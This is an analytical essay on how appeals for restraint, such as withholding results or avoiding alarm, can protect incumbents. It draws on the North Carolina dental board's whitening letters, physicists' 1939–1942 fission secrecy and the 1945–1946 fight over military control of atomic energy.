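# Calls for restraint in science and security that protected established institutions, and what they suggest for AI safety

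## What a call for restraint asks for, and how it can protect an incumbent

Governments, professional bodies and companies sometimes ask other people to hold back for the sake of safety. They may ask a scientist not to publish a result, an engineer not to build a device, or a doctor to wait for better evidence before warning patients. People have made such requests about atomic energy, cryptography (making and breaking codes), recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one organism into another), leaded petrol, tobacco, research on dangerous pathogens, and software flaws, and now make them about artificial intelligence. Some of these requests guarded against grave dangers. In several well-documented cases, the request also protected the position of whoever made it.

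An *appeal to restraint* is a request that others hold back from publishing, building, warning or taking part, on the ground that acting might do harm. For example, when a celebrity dies by suicide, charities ask newspaper editors to keep the story small and leave out the method, for fear that vulnerable readers will copy it. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) cites several studies that link press coverage of prominent suicides to later imitations.

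An *incumbent* is a body, such as an agency, expert community or firm, that already holds authority, a monopoly or a market in the matter at issue. Sociologists use the word similarly. Goldstone and Useem (2012), summarising a theory by Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam, describe incumbents as the actors who have the dominant influence in a field and set its rules to their own advantage, and challengers as those with fewer privileges and little say over the rules.

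One incumbent is the North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners, which licenses the state's dentists. By law, practising dentists fill six of its eight seats. Other dentists elect them, and fees from dentists and hygienists fund the board. From about 2003, kiosks in shopping malls, spas and salons began to whiten teeth for much less than dentists charged. Rosch described the board's response in *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners* (2011), written for a unanimous Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator. The board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters to 29 whitening businesses and manufacturers, and it wrote to mall operators asking them not to rent space to the kiosks. It had no legal power to order anyone to stop without going to court. The letters therefore amounted to requests for restraint on official letterhead, though some recipients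 took them for orders.

### Withholding knowledge and withholding alarm

People who urge caution may be making either of two requests. One is an *appeal to withhold*, which asks people to keep back knowledge that others could misuse. It rests on what Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard can lie in detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a bare idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. It can also lie in attention alone, when discussion points an adversary towards something potent that is already public, so an appeal to withhold can apply even to published facts. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea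 is valuable.

Someone who makes an *appeal not to alarm* asks people not to warn the public before the science is settled. The stated worry is that the warning may be false, and would frighten people or ruin a useful trade for nothing. Bostrom deliberately leaves false information out of his catalogue of information hazards, so the concept gives this appeal little support. If the warning is true, his terms describe only a hazard to the seller. He lists an embarrassment hazard, the risk that embarrassing facts will damage someone's reputation. He also notes that a wanted criminal faces an information hazard because the police may learn where he is, so anyone who invokes a hazard has to say who would suffer it.

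A call for restraint may ask people to withhold results, which slows a technology, or to avoid raising alarm, which shields it. When nobody yet knows whether a new process is dangerous, the two appeals put the burden of proof on opposite sides. An appeal to withhold asks others to treat the process as dangerous until someone shows that it is safe, while an appeal against alarm asks them to treat it as safe until someone proves that it is dangerous. A mistaken appeal also harms different people in each case. If researchers withhold results over an imaginary danger, they lose time and credit, and the people who would have used those results go without. If nobody raises the alarm about a real danger, people keep breathing, eating or handling the product.

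The difference between asking people to withhold knowledge and asking them not to cause alarm has a parallel in the study of regulatory capture, the process by which an industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Older theorists mostly had in mind rules that keep competitors out. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) widened the idea to include "corrosive" capture, in which industry pressure leaves the public with less regulation than would serve it. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, remarked that the older theorists would not have recognised a failure to act as capture. An appeal to withhold knowledge can work like a barrier to entry, because those who already have the knowledge keep using it and newcomers do without. An appeal not to cause alarm holds off regulators, and often customers' suspicion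 too.

### Three senses of protection

The claim that an appeal protected an incumbent can mean three things. The incumbent may have made the appeal to protect itself. It may have had other reasons, but foreseen the advantage and accepted it. Or the advantage may have been an unplanned by-product. Critics easily move from saying that an appeal helped an incumbent to saying that this was its purpose, although the two claims need very different evidence.

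Evidence about effects is enough to show that a call for restraint protected an incumbent as a by-product. Such evidence might show that rivals and critics left the field, lost their funding or fell silent after the appeal while the incumbent carried on. One must still compare this with what would have happened without the appeal. Engstrom (2013), calling for more rigour in claims of capture, pointed out that they require a prior conception of the public interest and a difficult counterfactual inquiry. Effects alone cannot show more than a by-product. Carpenter and Moss called it "deeply insufficient" for a finding of capture that regulation serves an industry well, since bureaucratic drift, coincidence, a mistake or good regulation could also explain that result. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners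 is virtually certain to find some.

Showing that an incumbent foresaw the advantage and accepted it requires evidence of what it knew, such as minutes in which somebody raised the objection or a narrower proposal that the incumbent rejected. It also helps to know who drafted the rule and whom they exempted. A body that asks everyone else to stop while it continues has at least had a chance to notice that it will benefit. But there may be a good reason for the exemption, such as the need to study a danger in order to defend against it, so the exemption is better evidence that the body foresaw the advantage than that it was motivated by it.

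Purpose is the hardest to establish. It usually takes internal papers, ideally from before the appeal, in which the incumbent gives protecting itself as a reason. It is easy to read too much into such papers. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission that regulated the railroads under the act could be of great use to them. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted. To establish capture, they require a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry, and intentional action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.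 They concede that this standard may miss some real capture, but they think observers currently find far too much of it.

Historical records sometimes contradict a claim of regulatory capture. Wallach describes one such case, the 1927 decision by US radio regulators not to widen the broadcasting band. Capture theorists had explained it as established broadcasters shutting out competitors. The historians David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the evidence and found that engineers, radio manufacturers and amateurs had all opposed the wider band, while broadcasters were split and some were its strongest supporters.

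A strict test of intent misses many ordinary cases. Wallach also describes James Kwak's argument that regulators can come to favour an industry because they identify with its people or defer to their status, without any bargain and perhaps without realising it. An official who sincerely believes that a matter belongs with his agency, and is glad to keep it there, fits the middle sense of protection best, and he is unlikely to have left incriminating written evidence.

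### When an appeal is both well founded and self-serving

An appeal can protect an incumbent in any of these senses and still be right. The best-known name for this pattern is "bootleggers and Baptists", from the economist Bruce Yandle. As the Cato Institute recounts, he observed that churchgoers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they limited competition. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether Sunday drinking did harm. Yandle concluded that lasting social regulation needs demand from both sorts of group. His *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* traces the idea to a 1983 article he wrote as executive director of the FTC, the agency that later challenged the dentists. In an appeal for restraint, the same institution may well be both the bootlegger and the Baptist.

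An accusation of self-interest cannot settle whether to comply with a call for restraint. Wallach complains that talk of capture lets accusers dismiss a policy's defenders as tools of special interests without having to show why the policy is bad. There are also arguments for heeding an appeal that one believes is mistaken. One is the unilateralist's curse, which can arise when any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone.

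A claimant's interests matter when outsiders have to take the claim on trust. Calls to withhold information often put them in that position, because the evidence of danger may itself be secret. Bostrom takes information hazards very seriously, but he observes that policies to restrict information "have often served special interests". He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to classified information is the main source of power for many insiders. The same caution applies to opponents of restraint. Bostrom expects scholars to be biased in favour of their own fields, and the owner of a teeth-whitening kiosk has a financial interest just as a dentist does.

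### Questions for comparing cases

We can compare calls for restraint by asking the same seven questions of each. The teeth-whitening dispute, as the FTC described it, is a small-scale example of how they apply.

| Question | The teeth-whitening letters |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | A licensing board, after complaints that came almost entirely from dentists |
| Was the danger real? | Perhaps, but the complaints often mentioned low prices and only rarely mentioned harm |
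| Who decided? | A dentist on the board directed each investigation; from 2007 the board sent letters on the strength of a complaint alone |
| Who had no say? | The whiteners and their customers; the board's one consumer member took no part in the investigations |
| Who could check the decision? | State courts, had the board gone to them; in the end, federal competition law |
| When was the restraint to end? | The board demanded that recipients stop, and offered no date or test for starting again |
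| Who gained? | Dentists, many of whom sold the same service at a higher price |

The dentists had a case. M. Alec Parker, the executive director of the state's dental society, told DrBicuspid's *FTC says NC dental board illegally blocked competition* that state law expressly counts removing stains from teeth as dentistry. He also objected that the FTC had not addressed patient safety, although he granted that injuries from whitening were quite rare. The board maintained that it was acting in consumers' best interests, but the US Supreme Court rejected that argument, according to Fox Business' *Supreme Court raps dental regulators over efforts to limit competition in teeth-whitening*. The FTC concluded that the board had sought to exclude its members' competitors and had succeeded. There was little doubt that the board wanted the kiosks gone, but its reason has to be inferred, largely from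 who complained and what they complained about.

The question about checks deserves the most attention because it can have a good answer even when the answers to the others are unclear. The Supreme Court decided the dentists' case by six votes to three. DentistryIQ's *Supreme Court issues ruling in North Carolina dental board, Federal Trade Commission* (2015) reported that the Court applied antitrust law to the board partly because the state did not properly oversee it. A board of dentists may be the right body to judge a dental risk, but someone else should review what it does, because it should not have the last word on whether dentists face competition. Time limits also help. An incumbent that asks others to wait until a set date, or until a test that outsiders can apply has been passed, gives up some of the control over how long its advantage lasts that it would keep if it asked them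 to wait until it was satisfied.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Most of what we know about the whitening letters comes from a trial in which a judge heard sixteen witnesses and admitted more than eight hundred exhibits. Evidence about the larger historical cases also came to light by luck, when a government declassified its files or a lawsuit forced a company to hand over its memos. People sue when they have lost something and suspect foul play, and historians look where they expect to find a story, so appeals that protected somebody are more likely to be documented.

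The distortion can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten out of a hundred appeals were meant to protect an incumbent, and that papers come to light in half of those ten but in only one in thirty of the other ninety. The public record then contains eight cases, five of them self-protective, so a reader would estimate that over sixty per cent of appeals are self-protective when the true figure is ten per cent. The real disclosure rates are unknown, so nobody can work back from the public record to the true figure.

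Successful restraint leaves especially little evidence. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas collected dozens of technologies that states or firms delayed, abandoned or never built, and he warned that his list may be an undercount because it includes only publicly documented cases. He argued that people remember disasters and failed treaties, while unbuilt technologies become obscure footnotes. Historians can also conclude that a project was dropped because it was technically hopeless when the real reason was concern about its risks. If a few scientists once agreed informally not to run an experiment, and no catastrophe followed, there may be no record of their decision.

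The gap could also hide incumbents that silenced their critics completely. They would have left no lawsuit or leaked memo, and their appeals would look today like ordinary prudence or go unnoticed. So the bias does not always make those who ask for restraint look worse. The surviving cases are good evidence of the steps by which an appeal can come to protect an incumbent, but very weak evidence of how often that happens.

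## Agreement among peers to withhold results: nuclear fission, 1939–1942

In early 1939, Leo Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing. He was a Hungarian refugee in New York with no job or home, and he had no agency, licence or market to defend. A few weeks earlier, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, had found that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process called fission that releases a great deal of energy. Szilard saw that if each split also released new neutrons, these might split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which somebody might use to build a bomb. He wanted physicists in America, Britain and France to find out whether fission released neutrons and, if it did, to keep the result from Germany.

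Leo Szilard had tried something similar in 1935, before anyone knew of fission, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Under his plan, only nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would have seen results in the dangerous area. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought secrecy was contrary to science and his chain reaction was unworkable, as it was with the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money, because he had patented the chain reaction.

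The patent is the closest thing to a private stake here. According to a footnote in Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw it in December 1938, then changed his mind when he heard about fission. His letter reinstating it is dated 2 February 1939, the same day he wrote to Paris about secrecy. But he had earlier persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, which an inventor hoping to sell licences would have had little reason to do.

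### The refusal in Paris

Szilard first met resistance at Columbia University from Enrico Fermi, its leading nuclear physicist, who had just arrived from Italy. Fermi's response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" When Szilard and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

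In his letter of 2 February Szilard told Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris team, that some Americans were discussing whether to hold back results, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned that he was working on fission, but did not bring up secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed the Americans had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

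The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed for secrecy. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and arranged a delay. After he heard about the French note, he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, and a chain reaction depends on it.

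On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of Halban, cabled a proposal to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had been first. The journals would delay printing until it was certain that publication could do no harm, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Nobody specified who would judge when publication had become safe. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, or that important results would stay secret, but he went along with the plan.

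The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. After one more exchange of cables, Joliot-Curie chose to publish. He had little sympathy for secrecy in principle, and his team expected nuclear power well before nuclear weapons. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. If others published first, the French risked losing the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear energy. They did not believe that papers circulated among four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had made their discovery before them, so the secret seemed to be leaking already. Much of this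 comes from what the team remembered many years later, and it is hard to say which reason mattered most. Still, the clearest self-interest in the affair favored publishing.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries. It is unclear how long withholding it would have delayed them, since German physicists already knew about fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves.

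American official histories attribute the collapse of the scheme to Joliot-Curie. These include OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, from the US Department of Energy, and the Smyth Report, the physicist Henry Smyth's 1945 government account of the bomb project, available as Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. But it was George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who decided to print the Columbia papers. According to Szilard, he did so on a false premise. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and inferred that they were common knowledge. In fact, Szilard himself had told Goldhaber under a pledge of secrecy.

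### The review committee of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States mostly carried on. In February 1940 Szilard held back a paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a doctoral thesis already in proof. He recognised that this was a lot to ask of a physicist who had not yet made a name, and suggested a fund to compensate such people. The government's uranium committee did not act on this. In April an admiral observing a committee meeting suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

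In the spring of 1940 Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist and member of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, proposed to the Council that a committee control publication. The Council set up a Reference Committee for all fields of military interest and put Breit in charge of its subcommittee on uranium. He asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission that they were unsure about printing. He usually circulated each paper to the other members by post, then told the editor what they had decided. They passed some papers as innocuous and restricted the rest to a limited number of researchers.

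Breit offered authors delayed credit. He expected to publish the papers eventually, perhaps as a book, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. This addressed the Paris group's fear of losing priority, but authors had to trust that the promise would be kept. In 1945 Smyth was still only hoping that it would be possible to publish the papers "at least in part".

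Some scientists and editors had doubts, but they agreed. Ernest Lawrence, who led nuclear physics at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. The German advance through France and a lapse on 15 June probably each persuaded more people than the design of the scheme did. That day the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on making neptunium from uranium, the first step towards plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Weeks before, Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that predicted the whole sequence. McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested about the letter.

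Smyth judged the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication" and stressed that it was purely voluntary. But he added that war work soon occupied most physicists, so hardly any papers reached the committee. The scheme therefore had to hold back eager authors only briefly. Weart goes slightly too far in describing it as the work of physicists alone, with no government participation. Lyman Briggs, a member of Breit's subcommittee, directed the National Bureau of Standards and chaired the government's uranium committee.

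### What the withheld graphite figure was worth

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was a candidate, but nobody knew how many neutrons it absorbed. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured this and found that it absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, but he did so when Pegram later asked him to.

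Weart argued that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, working in Heidelberg, concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the wartime reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data. Reactor graphite should absorb as few neutrons as possible, and physicists express this absorption in millibarns. Bothe had put his Siemens graphite at 9.2 millibarns. The corrected figure is about 7.7, compared with 4.1 for the graphite that National Carbon made for Fermi's first working reactor. Bothe's graphite was indeed unsuitable, because it contained too much boron. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen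 measured the boron a few months later, and the German army acknowledged it in a review of February 1942, but held that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Germany was short of the coke needed to make graphite, and American petroleum coke had stopped arriving in January 1940. The Americans succeeded only after they found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania.

The secret number was also less revealing than it seems. Fermi's figure of 3.0 millibarns for pure carbon was close to the modern value, but Park and colleagues think errors in his method produced the match. A repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted 3 millibarns in his work for the German army in 1939.

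A published American figure might still have prompted Bothe to look harder for impurities. After the war a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but a reactor needed hundreds of tons. The evidence that secrecy about graphite kept Germany from a reactor is therefore weak. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarises the historian Mark Walker's broader explanation for the lack of a German bomb, which is that German officials and scientists did not expect nuclear weapons to be ready in time for a war they thought they would win quickly. Silence may also have hindered the Allies, since Weart notes that the British, and the French scientists who had escaped to England, also regarded carbon as an unlikely moderator.

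### Georgy Flerov and the missing papers

A gap in the journals can reveal secret research, much as Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression can show an adversary where to look. The standard example is Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in the New York Review of Books, Flerov failed to persuade colleagues or officials to resume nuclear research after the German invasion. He then noticed that American journals were publishing no new papers on nuclear physics, concluded that there must be a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

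There is good evidence that Flerov noticed the silence and wrote the letter, but much less that the letter changed anything. The reviewer thought it unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's profile, *Georgy Flerov*, leaves open whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet intelligence had better sources. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway, a spy in London confirmed in September 1941, seven months before the letter, that Britain had decided to build a bomb. The Soviets also obtained a British committee's report that a bomb was feasible. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* likewise credits secret reports with turning the Kremlin's attention to nuclear scientists.

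Published papers also had some effect. In February 1941 Maslov urged the Soviet defence commissar to pursue atomic energy for military purposes, and based his case on research papers that had mostly appeared abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), described a "bitter dispute" in Russia over whether scientists or spies deserved more credit for the Soviet bomb. The Flerov story, in which a physicist deduces the American secret from journals, helps the scientists' side.

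### How the physicists lost control

The physicists who wanted secrecy also wanted the government involved. In March 1939 Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner told his colleagues that the matter was too serious for them to handle alone. Later that year Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, to President Roosevelt, who appointed the uranium committee under Briggs. When the committee went quiet, Szilard pressed it by proposing to publish his withheld reactor paper unless the government asked him not to and was willing to act.

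The government soon began to invoke secrecy against the people who had asked for it. While arranging a meeting in the spring of 1940, Briggs said that Szilard and Fermi should not attend because the matters were secret. This was partly a misunderstanding, and both men went. In June, however, Briggs told a group of scientific advisers that it would dissolve at the end of its first meeting. He explained that if the project failed and Congress investigated, it would be awkward to have spent money on the advice of people who were not long-standing American citizens. Szilard and Fermi were not citizens, and Wigner had only recently become one.

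Roosevelt then placed the uranium committee under the National Defense Research Committee, which Vannevar Bush chaired. Breit, Pegram and Harold Urey had seats on the reorganized committee, but Szilard, Fermi, Wigner and Teller did not. The four lost their say in policy but kept working on the problem. Columbia put Szilard on its payroll that November, and by the summer of 1941 Fermi was chairing a subsection on theory. In the autumn of 1941 Roosevelt agreed to confine policy discussions to himself, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff, Bush and Bush's colleague James Conant.

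The Army took over the bomb project in 1942, and General Leslie Groves enforced what Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, calls a strict policy of compartmentalization, which divided information among the people inside the project. Szilard's 1939 plan, by contrast, kept results from outsiders but let cooperating laboratories read each other's manuscripts, which gave them a reason to join. Roebke (2021), in *To the Grave*, lists wiretaps, background checks, press censorship and oaths among Groves's other methods, and writes that the physicists "abdicated their responsibility" to institutions more adept at secrecy. That judgment is harsh on people whom the government had removed from its committee for being foreigners. Military secrecy would probably have come with the war anyway, as it had in Europe, so it is hard to blame the physicists' appeal for the Army's control of the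 subject.

Their agreement did leave the scientists badly placed to end it. Under Weisskopf's cable, the restraint would end once there was certainty, but nobody was appointed to decide when that point had been reached, and Breit had promised publication without setting a date. According to Wilson, the scientists who administered wartime secrecy saw its most severe restrictions as temporary. Szilard and Teller later argued strongly for open publication, but by then the Army, and from 1945 Congress, controlled the decision.

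## Who holds the secrets: the fight over military control of atomic energy, 1945–1946

After the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the War Department asked the scientists who had built the bombs to stay quiet a little longer. Leo Szilard remembered a request "to exercise the greatest possible reserve". Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, traces the request to General Groves and thinks laboratory leaders probably passed it on. The scientists were already forming local associations, but these groups kept silent in public for two months.

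During those months the War Department had a bill ready that would decide who controlled atomic research in peacetime. In *Liminal 1946*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) dates the draft to the final weeks of the war, so officials who asked for silence could foresee that it would keep the bill's most likely critics out of the debate. But they may not have asked for silence to help the bill. People who knew parts of the secret were about to return to universities and companies, and Groves had an ordinary reason to worry about what they might say.

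### The May–Johnson bill

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up an Interim Committee to advise President Truman on the bomb. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, General Royall, a War Department official, and William Marbury, a private lawyer, worked with this committee on the bill. Wellerstein adds that Vannevar Bush and James Conant helped.

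On 3 October Truman urged Congress to quickly pass the bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored. He granted that restricting scientific communication might seem drastic, but argued that the bomb involved "forces of nature too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts" (quoted in Wellerstein, 2012, *A tale of openness and secrecy*). Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* reports that the affected agencies had already approved the bill, but the National WWII Museum writes that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other department had.

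Under the bill, a commission of military and civilian experts would have had sole custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information. A full-time administrator and a deputy would have held much of the power. Civilians were supposed to fill both posts, but the president could appoint officers instead if he declared a security threat. The commission would also have decided what was secret. Accounts of the penalty for disclosure vary: Atomic Archive gives ten years in prison and a fine of $100,000, Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, ten years and $10,000, and the National WWII Museum five years and $100,000. Even five years would have been a severe penalty for a physicist who misjudged what he could tell a colleague.

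May allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October, and the witnesses were close to the War Department. Groves, Bush and Conant argued that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy. Bush said that in a "nationalistic world" every people would try to catch up with anything so powerful. Isaiah Bowman of Johns Hopkins University told the committee that only the military phase of the war was over.

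They were right to be afraid, because the Soviet Union was trying hard to build a bomb in secret and its spies had penetrated the American project. But the danger was a better argument for government ownership of plants and bomb material than for letting military officers run the agency. In a letter of 1 February 1946 (Truman Library, 1946), Truman called the drawbacks of a government monopoly small compared with the danger of private ownership, and he asked for a commission made up entirely of civilians.

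Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, found the bill acceptable, though with some misgivings. Fermi had resisted Szilard's plea for secrecy in 1939, but he now accepted a secrecy bill that Szilard was fighting. Drueding notes that the leading scientists who stayed out of the campaign, among them Lawrence, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Conant and Compton, could already influence the government through advisory posts. They expected to be inside a closed system, so they had less to fear from it than a junior physicist did. They may also have thought a flawed law was better than none.

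### Why Chicago and Oak Ridge objected

Many scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had put up with military control during the war but refused to accept it in peacetime. They wanted to exchange results freely again. They also pointed out that the bill directed the commission to promote science and the general welfare but included no means of enforcing this.

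Their most important objection concerned oversight. In a petition to May's committee, the Chicago and Oak Ridge associations wrote that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its security rules could prevent anyone from disclosing the policies that deserved criticism. Critics of an ordinary agency can ask to see its files, but this commission would decide which files were too dangerous to show and could send a person to prison for showing them. The objection applied even to an honest commission, which would also find it easier to classify a mistake than to explain it.

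They also argued more broadly that there was "no secret to be kept". Soviet physicists could discover the facts of nature as well as Americans could, so secrecy would slow a rival slightly and greatly harm American science. But the Soviets thought American information worth stealing, which suggests that it saved them time. Even so, a ban on publication does little to stop a spy who already works in the laboratory.

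The scientists had interests of their own, including their careers and their freedom to publish. Szilard testified that the bill would keep young people out of the field, as did Herbert Anderson, whom Szilard had persuaded to withhold his doctoral thesis in 1940. Some critics used these interests to make another appeal for restraint, asking the scientists to confine themselves to established scientific fact. According to Drueding, the scientists ignored them and claimed authority over atomic politics as well as atomic physics. Knowing how a reactor works helps in judging how long a physical fact can stay hidden, a question on which the bill's supporters also claimed authority, though it does not make anyone an expert on the Soviet Union.

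### The campaign and Truman's retreat

Szilard, Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Scientists at the different sites telephoned and telegraphed one another about the bill. Garisto observes that the wartime project had made this easier, because the Army had gathered researchers into a few large laboratories and connected them as never before. The sharpest argument was at Los Alamos, where loyalty to Oppenheimer was strong. On 16 October Willy Higinbotham wrote that his colleagues there were discussing the bill "for all we are worth" and had not reached agreement.

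May added a second day of hearings on 18 October. By the end of the month the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week, and their delegates had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small office and one secretary. Most of its members were young, and only six of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November were 35 or older. In Chicago the scientists also recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, who argued that the government could not support a bill that amounted to a judgement on how best to do research, according to the Nuclear Museum. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, also joined the campaign.

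Senator Arthur Vandenberg meanwhile used a parliamentary manoeuvre to delay the bill in the Senate. John Snyder, a senior aide to Truman, gave the president an analysis of the bill's faults, including its neglect of peaceful research. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. It is hard to separate the effect of the lobbying from that of Vandenberg and Snyder, but Vandenberg's delay would have mattered far less if nobody had used the time to organise.

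### McMahon's bill and the Canadian spy ring

On 22 October the Senate created a Special Committee on Atomic Energy with eleven members. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut who saw a chance to make atomic energy his issue, became its chairman. Edwin Johnson, the sponsor of the bill under attack, was also a member, according to the committee's record at the American Institute of Physics. Condon advised the committee, and its members spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics.

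On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, which proposed a civilian commission and included a clause in favour of spreading scientific information. Groves opposed it. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, he thought its security provisions were weak and the military presence too small, and he disliked requiring commissioners to serve full time because he expected part-time posts to attract more eminent people. In his February letter Truman sided with McMahon on civilian control and asked for a guarantee that controls on information would not "stifle scientific progress".

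That same month the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected and exposed it. Wellerstein, a historian who specializes in the subject, states that Groves himself leaked the story to the press, but his post cites no document for this. Garisto mentions only a spying incident and does not say who publicized it, so the claim rests on Wellerstein's word alone.

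If Wellerstein is right, Groves, who had asked the scientists for reserve, made a secret public when that helped his side. Wellerstein thinks Groves was not very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important, and that the leak helped him by wrecking the campaign against secrecy. Groves's motive is less certain than the leak's effect. The report was true, and legislators drafting a secrecy law had good reason to know about it. But an official who controls secret evidence can release the part that supports him when it will help him most, while his opponents can use only what is already public.

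McMahon and his colleagues became more cautious. In April the committee added the Restricted Data clause and a Military Liaison Committee, which gave the armed forces an official role in atomic affairs. Drueding writes that opponents of the changes were now portrayed as possible spies. The scientists' movement had also lost momentum, and Wellerstein says it kept silent because the scientists just wanted a law that did not put the military in charge. In the House, members who thought McMahon's bill too lax added Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks on everyone with access to Restricted Data and raised the maximum penalty to death. A House-Senate conference removed many of the House's additions but kept these two. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

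### How the information clauses changed

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's bill, December 1945 | The Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agency | A mixed commission with a powerful administrator and deputy | Five full-time commissioners | Five full-time commissioners |
| Role of the armed forces | Officers could hold both top posts under a declared threat | Too small, in Groves's view | A liaison committee with a route of appeal to the president |
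| What is secret | Whatever the commission marks as secret | Nothing by special rule, according to Wellerstein | All data in the field until the AEC releases them |
| Heaviest penalty for disclosure | Five or ten years in prison, depending on the account | None of its own, if Wellerstein is right | Death |

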